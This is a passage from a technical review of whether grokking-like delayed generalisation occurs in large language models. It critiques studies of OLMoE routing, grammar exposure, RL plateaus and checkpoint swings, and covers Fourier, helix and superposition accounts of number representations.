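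Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that fine-tuning leaves it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay. The fine-tuning data for mathematics consisted of mathematical problems, so a late checkpoint might learn more from them than an early one. Li and colleagues doubled the size of the fine-tuning module in one area and got similar results, but they still fine-tuned every checkpoint.

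Muckatira and colleagues also object that the study defines grokking by the training loss, without a validation split. In toy experiments, the held-out entries come from the same table as the training entries. OLMoE's benchmark questions differ from its training text in format and difficulty as well as novelty, so delayed improvement on them could have several causes.

### Routes through the experts

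Li and colleagues also examined what changed inside OLMoE while the loss stayed flat. They recorded each text's route, meaning the experts it used most in each layer, and compared routes by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into another. Early in training, nearly all texts had similar routes. The routes diverged while the model was memorising, and those of texts from the same area later became more similar. Routes for mathematics and code did not converge with each other, which is evidence against a general change in the router as the cause of the convergence within each area.

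A second measure, pathway consistency, compares a text's routing in neighbouring layers. Both measures followed benchmark accuracy much more closely than the training loss did:

| Area | Correlation of edit distance with accuracy | Correlation of consistency with accuracy | Correlation of training loss with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 |
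| Commonsense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

These correlations were computed from very few points, because Li and colleagues used only the checkpoints after accuracy began rising steadily. The rank correlations they report for mathematics and commonsense, 0.9487 and 0.9747, are exactly what four and five checkpoints would give if both quantities rose together apart from one tie. Almost anything that changes steadily during training, including the number of training steps, would correlate strongly with accuracy over so short a series, which is the weakness the prime-number parody exposes.

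The theory offered to explain the measures links simpler routing to better generalisation, but it assumes that the router is fixed and that the experts stay close to their starting weights, as in lazy training. It therefore can't describe routes that change during training.

The routing measures could still help monitor a run, since they need no test questions. A stronger test would be to choose a threshold on one run and use it to predict when accuracy rises in another.

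### Grammar with and without exposure

Muckatira and colleagues built a substitute for the missing split, which brought their experiment closer to the toy design. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

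For each pair, they extracted the shortest phrase that shows the error, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference". They counted the pair as exposed if either version appeared word for word in the training text. The lag is the number of steps between a model reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the unexposed pairs.

Only six of the 67 grammar tests in the benchmark were suitable. The models learned many of the others too early or never learned them, and some had no short phrase to search for or too few exposed pairs. The selection did not require the exposed pairs to improve first. The 60-million-parameter model gave these results in three runs:

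| Grammar test | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 1 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 2 | 300, 900, threshold not reached | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There" with raising verbs | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

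To test significance, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided the pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. These divisions rarely produced lags as long as those in the five tests, so the lag is unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared without any fine-tuning of the models.

However, exposure may not be its cause. Phrases that occur in a sample of web text tend to contain common words, which a model learns sooner. Random divisions control for the sizes of the groups but not for this difference in word frequency. The definition of exposure makes the frequency explanation more plausible, because a pair counts as exposed even if its phrase first appears near the end of the 2,000 steps. The exposed groups typically reached 80% in the first half of training, when some of their phrases had probably not yet appeared. A pair also counts as exposed if the phrase that appears is the ungrammatical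 one, although seeing "Paula reference" should hardly help a model to reject it. Removing chosen phrases from the training text and repeating the run would separate the effect of exposure from that of word frequency.

Unlike in arithmetic grokking, the model was also still far from fitting its training data when the unexposed pairs improved. An accuracy of 80% on a two-way choice is well short of a complete fit, and the overall training loss was still falling quickly, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000. All the lags are also shorter than the 1,000 steps that Liu and colleagues required for grokking, though steps in such different models are hard to compare. The experiment shows that the model improves on familiar examples before unfamiliar ones, which could happen without a separate stage of memorisation.

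Muckatira and colleagues report that the model compressed the unexposed phrases, or needed fewer bits to encode them, mostly during the delay. But the period they mark as the delay begins at step 100, almost at the start of training. About 75% of the fall in training loss between steps 100 and 2,000 had happened by step 600, so much of the compression may be ordinary early learning.

### A dimension that rises instead of falling

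In toy transformers, the embeddings spread over many directions and then collapse onto a few as the network generalises. Muckatira and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the model's internal vector for the ungrammatical sentence from its vector for the grammatical one, and called the result a concept vector. In all five grammar tests, the effective rank of the test's concept vectors was higher after accuracy on the unexposed pairs reached 80% than at step 100.

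Effective rank uses the same formula as effective dimension in the toy transformer, but applies it to shares of the singular values, which measure the vectors' spread in each direction. Liu and colleagues used shares of variance, which depend on the squares of those values. For singular values of 3 and 1, the shares are 75% and 25%, which gives an effective rank of 1.75. Squaring the values first gives shares of 90% and 10%, and an effective dimension of 1.38. Effective rank therefore gives more weight to directions with less spread.

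The vectors also represent different things. The toy measure describes the embeddings of numbers, which all belong to one circular pattern, whereas a concept vector contains every difference between two particular sentences, including the meaning of the changed word as well as its grammar. As the model learns to tell more verbs apart, these differences may spread over more directions. The effective rank of the whole set could then rise even as a low-dimensional representation of grammar forms within it.

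Timing also complicates the comparison. Truong found that embeddings in some toy networks compress only long after generalisation. The unexposed pairs in Muckatira and colleagues' study typically took between 600 and 1,100 steps to reach 80%, and the study stopped at step 2,000, so it could easily have missed a later fall in rank. The rising rank is therefore weak evidence against the toy account, though it doesn't support it.

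### Long plateaus in reinforcement learning

The most dramatic jumps come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used it to teach Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to solve puzzles in a programming language they had invented. The model had to write programs that sort robots by the colours on a tape. Before training, it solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

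Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed during the first 100 or so steps, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. Similar jumps occurred on other programming tasks and in a 14-billion-parameter model, Nemotron. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution.

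Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but their curves show success on the training problems. The model was failing those problems during the plateau, so it had not memorised the answers. If held-out success rose together with training success, the run would count as comprehension under the four-outcome scheme, however long the plateau lasted.

The training method can explain the plateau without any change from memorising to generalising. It learns by comparing 16 attempts at the same problem, so a problem provides a signal only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Each step covers 48 problems. If every attempt has the same probability of success, the number of problems with at least one success is

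48 × [1 − (1 − p)¹⁶]

where p is that probability. At p = 0.1%, this is less than one problem per step. At 1% it is about seven, and at 10% about 39. Each success makes further successes more likely, which supplies more signal, so slow progress at the start can turn into a sudden rise.

Two of Sun and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. In one, the researchers saved successful solutions and reused them later, and the jump came earlier. In the other, training first on puzzles about matching colour patterns allowed the model to master the target puzzles, which involve similar patterns. Equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers did not help. Both results suggest that the model mainly lacked successful attempts to learn from.

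### Later evidence from larger models

Studies from autumn 2026 followed larger models in more detail, and none found a single delayed transition. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined checkpoints of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and of a second model family, Apertus. They used prompts in which a superficial pattern suggests a wrong answer. One prompt gives three arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of 8.

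The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable, so it had not lost the ability to subtract. The swings remained when Wen and colleagues measured probabilities instead of accuracy. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints made the swings smaller but did not remove them. A single further training step changed almost nothing, which rules out step-to-step noise as the cause. The smaller model often followed the superficial pattern throughout training.

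Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which one dominates. Varma and colleagues also describe competing circuits, but in their efficiency account, training on the same kind of data should keep favouring the same circuit. The competition Wen and colleagues propose leads to repeated reversals. Olmo 3's data came in random order from the same mix throughout the period studied, so small differences between stretches would have to be enough to cause these reversals.

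Such swings also make the OLMoE result harder to interpret. Ten widely spaced checkpoints could easily miss a collapse and recovery within 40 billion tokens. Li and colleagues concentrated on questions that the model kept answering correctly, which excludes most questions with repeated reversals. If OLMoE behaves like Olmo 3, some of its apparent delays could reflect only the last of several switches.

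*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines whether memorisation comes first in Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. In the 1-billion-parameter model, texts that it would eventually memorise stood out from similar texts within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, it correctly predicted more than 80% of their tokens, almost twice the share for the other texts. The model's score on the grammar benchmark that Muckatira and colleagues used reached its first plateau at about that time.

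Much memorisation therefore happened before or while the model learned basic grammar, which is roughly the order seen in grokking. But the two processes overlapped, and halfway through training, long after that first plateau in grammar, the model could reproduce only about half of the texts word for word. Memorising passages and learning grammar are also different tasks, so their order doesn't show that the model first memorised grammatical examples and later found the rule. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes the reverse of grokking, a smooth shift from representations based on generalisation to representations based on memorisation.

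The effect of model size is also unclear. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) further trained Pythia models and tested whether they extended newly learned properties to related categories. With a fixed amount of data, larger models memorised faster but generalised more slowly. Eichin and colleagues studied the original Pythia runs and found that larger models did not memorise faster. In Song and Ye's toy networks, larger models both memorised and generalised faster.

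On most tests, Muckatira and colleagues' smallest model also reached 80% on unexposed pairs before their largest one did. They suggest that limited capacity may force a small model to find general patterns sooner. However, they trained the largest model at half the learning rate of the other two, which could explain the difference by itself.

### What is missing for a phase diagram

The language-model studies mostly followed existing runs or changed one setting at a time:

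| Study | Training data varied | Model size varied | Regularisation varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | tokens per update | no | dropout and weight decay, each switched on once |
| Li and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Muckatira and colleagues | no | three sizes, but with two learning rates | no |
| Sun and colleagues | type of puzzle and order of training | two models from different families | no |
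| Wen and colleagues | selection of pretraining data | two sizes of Olmo 3 | no |
| Eichin and colleagues | no | six sizes | no |

None of these studies varied two settings together to find where a delay begins or ends. Lv and colleagues came closest to testing regularisation, but they added only two settings, too few to locate such a boundary. Muckatira and colleagues compared exposed and unexposed examples within one training set, which does not show what happens when the number of exposed examples changes.

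The experiments that mixed invented biographies into web text have most of the design needed to test for delayed generalisation, because they varied both model size and the share of added material. Researchers could similarly add a fixed set of exercises that follow a rule, repeat it during pretraining and keep other exercises for testing. Frequent checkpoints would show whether the model fits the repeated exercises long before it solves the new ones. Repeating the run with different numbers of exercises, model sizes and strengths of weight decay would produce a phase diagram that researchers could compare with those of the toy networks.

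## Do large language models form the representations found in toy models?

Toy transformers learn modular addition by placing numbers on circles and adding their angles. Researchers have since found numbers arranged in circles inside language models with billions of parameters, so the two kinds of network can end up with similar representations, though not necessarily by the same process. When Xu and colleagues gave a small network sines and cosines from the start, it generalised with no delay. Finding circles in a trained model therefore doesn't show whether it ever grokked, and researchers would need measurements taken during training to tell.

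### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

Even in ordinary addition, the last digit wraps around, so 7 + 5 and 17 + 5 both end in 2. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that language models use this pattern. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260, and it answered 99.7% of held-out problems correctly. They then split each layer's scores for the possible answers into waves along the number line. Among the short waves, periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. A wave of period 2 separates even answers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 picks out a last digit. Much longer waves indicate the rough size of the answer.

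Removing the long or the short waves from different parts of the network had very different effects on accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit these separate roles. Without long waves in the feed-forward layers, the model's answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct. Its answers were off by less than 6 without short waves in the attention layers.

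The short waves came from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from random weights, it reached only 94.4% accuracy, had no such waves and was often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached 54% from random weights, but 100% with all five seeds when its number embeddings were copied from a pretrained model and then frozen. A language model that learns addition quickly may therefore have already completed the slow part of the learning during pretraining on text.

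### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without any fine-tuning: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. In all three, the internal vector for a number a was close to

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

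where C is a matrix fitted to the model. One number places a along a line, and four pairs place it on four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. On the circle of period 10, 37 is at 252° and 25 is at 180°. Their sum, 432°, is the same angle as 72°, which belongs to every number ending in 2. On the circle of period 100, the angles add up to 223.2°, the angle of 62.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix, since a good fit doesn't prove that it does. They ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced its vector for that number with the helix fit's vector for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. For comparison, they also inserted the model's actual vector for the right number and a version of it that kept only the main principal components.

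| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

At the best layer for each method, the helix recovered about 86% of the effect for addition. For multiplication and division, it did worse than the principal components, so the vectors contain useful structure that the helix does not capture.

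In GPT-J, 20 of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' total effect, and 11 of the 28 feed-forward layers accounted for 95% of the layers' total effect. The model could answer 80% of the problems with only 1% of the neurons kept. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of those neurons with values calculated from the helix, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

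The account is weakest at its central step, where layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. These layers presumably use the same trigonometric identities as the toy transformer, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that calculation. The helix for a + b also had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a model may use the angle method together with other methods.

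### One algorithm or many rules?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they selected the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers for each arithmetic operation, and matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when a subtraction has a result in that range. Each rule raises the right answer's score a little, and the combined effect is usually enough for the model to answer correctly. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

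The two accounts overlap. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and its response also contains a wave of period 2. They accept that waves matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. Their classification is fairly permissive, since they defined the rules by looking at the neurons and required only a 60% overlap for a neuron to match a rule.

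In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron follows a simple pattern, as Nikankin and colleagues found, but the outputs of a group add up to an arrow pointing to the sum's angle on that group's circle. For small sums in this model, "many rules" and "one algorithm" thus seem to describe the same mechanism at different levels. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also notes that rules of thumb and exact calculation can coexist in one model.

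Feucht and colleagues found that Llama arranges the months in a circle like those in toy models but does not use the circle to calculate. When asked "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle. To test this, they copied part of the model's internal state from month questions into ordinary addition problems. On a circle of 12 months, 14 and 2 would be the same point, but the model typically answered 14 (or sometimes 114). The test also separated 9 from 21, although both stand for September. Similar geometry is therefore weak evidence of a similar algorithm unless an intervention shows that the model uses that geometry.

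Waves also don't guarantee that a model can add longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that training improved a model's representation of remainders, but its accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits. This doesn't weaken the comparison with toy networks, because a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 can't add larger numbers either, as it has no embeddings for them.

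### Gradual learning from text

Nikankin and colleagues also examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of pretraining to the final step, 143,000. The rules that the fully trained model uses appeared gradually. At every checkpoint, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so no separate mechanism was doing the arithmetic while the rules developed. If the model had grokked arithmetic, a memorising circuit should have come first. But step 23,000 was the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, so the model may have switched from memorising to general rules before then.

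In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how number embeddings form and distinguished waves from usable structure. Suppose the embeddings of 0 to 5 are the single numbers 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. These contain a wave of period 2, because odd numbers are on average 1 higher than even ones, but no single cut-off separates odd from even. Fu and colleagues found waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. Usable structure was rarer. They trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether straight boundaries could sort the embeddings by last digit, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect sorting). A transformer scored 85, while an LSTM stayed near 0 despite having stronger waves.

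The waves and the usable structure both grew smoothly during the transformer's pretraining. Smooth internal change doesn't rule out grokking, since Nanda and colleagues' circuit also formed gradually while test accuracy stayed low. Fu and colleagues contrast the smooth growth with grokking, but a fairer comparison would track accuracy on sums as well as the embeddings.

Their experiments on addition alone provide a better contrast. They trained transformers of the same design from random weights on about 500,000 sums up to 999, repeated roughly 1,000 times. With the AdamW optimiser, one run grokked and another never generalised. In both, the embeddings stayed close to chance on the remainder tests. The run that grokked therefore did so without developing the remainder structure, at least in its embeddings, whereas the text-trained transformer developed that structure without a sudden transition.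 Fu and colleagues also found nearly perfect sorting by remainder on division by 2, 5 and 10 in released models of up to 671 billion parameters, but they tracked how the structure developed only in the small model.

### Expansion and compression during pretraining

Number embeddings are a small part of a language model. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured geometry more broadly, in OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion. For thousands of pieces of text, they took the vector that the last layer computes at the final token. Their main measure, RankMe, uses the same formula as the effective dimension D of toy embeddings. A second measure, α, describes how quickly the variation falls from one principal direction to the next:

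variation in direction i ∝ i^(−α)

A larger α means that a few directions contain more of the variation. While the training loss fell almost steadily, the geometry went through three phases:

| Phase | Change in geometry | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | vectors collapse onto a few directions | output is repetitive |
| Expansion ("entropy-seeking") | effective dimension grows two- to threefold | predictions increasingly match short word sequences in the training text |
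| Compression ("compression-seeking") | main directions gain a larger share of the variation | accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rises sharply |

The last two phases resemble what happened in the toy transformers of Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, where D rose until the network generalised and then fell. Li, Agrawal and colleagues write that accuracy on TriviaQA "groks", but their models had not fitted their training data before TriviaQA accuracy rose, and accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both expansion and compression. They call their findings mainly correlational.

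The compressed states also differ greatly. Nanda and colleagues' toy transformer performed better when they kept only its five key frequencies. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the ten main directions in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on SciQ fell from 84% to 23%, about chance. When they removed those ten directions and kept the rest, accuracy was 85%. The language model still depended on many minor directions, and nothing like a single circle dominated its representations. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, expansion and compression also recurred late in training.

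The causes probably differ as well. Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced the phases in a simple linear model, but compression disappeared if all tokens were equally common or if the vectors had at least as many dimensions as there were tokens. The toy transformer trained modulo 53 met both of these conditions, since its 53 numbers were about equally common and its embeddings had 256 dimensions, but its embeddings still collapsed onto a circle.

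Compression is also not a reliable sign of better generalisation. In a Llama-based model, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the effective dimension. The model then solved more mathematics problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256, which suggests that its solutions had become less varied.

### A toy model checked against released models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) makes a prediction about language models that can be tested without following the models' training. Its toy model compresses many features into a vector with m dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. If there are more features than dimensions, the model can either leave out the rare features or store all the features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

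Weight decay controls how many features the toy model stores. With ordinary weight decay, the model drops rare features, and its loss depends on how common the dropped features are. With negative weight decay, which pushes each feature's vector towards a length of 1, the model stores nearly all features. The loss then comes mostly from overlaps between the vectors, whose average square is about 1/m, where m is the model's width. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies.

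To test this, Liu, Liu and Gore treated each token as a feature and examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the models' output vectors for different tokens roughly followed 1/m. They then fitted the loss with

loss = A / m^k + B

where A is a constant and B the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size. The toy model predicts k = 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

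This check was possible because the toy model makes a numerical prediction about width, output weights and loss, which every open model has. Token frequencies in text are also easy to count. Testing theories of grokking usually requires more, such as a known rule, a record of training and held-out examples of the same task. The four model families cover a wide range of widths, so the researchers could test a trend instead of a single value.

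The match only partly supports the mechanism. Randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so that result doesn't show that training arranged the vectors in any special way. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and the extra layers could account for some of the fall in loss. Liu, Liu and Gore did not retrain any language models with different weight decay values, so the role of weight decay in these models remains untested. The released models show strong superposition without the negative weight decay that produced it in the toy model, and the researchers do not know why.
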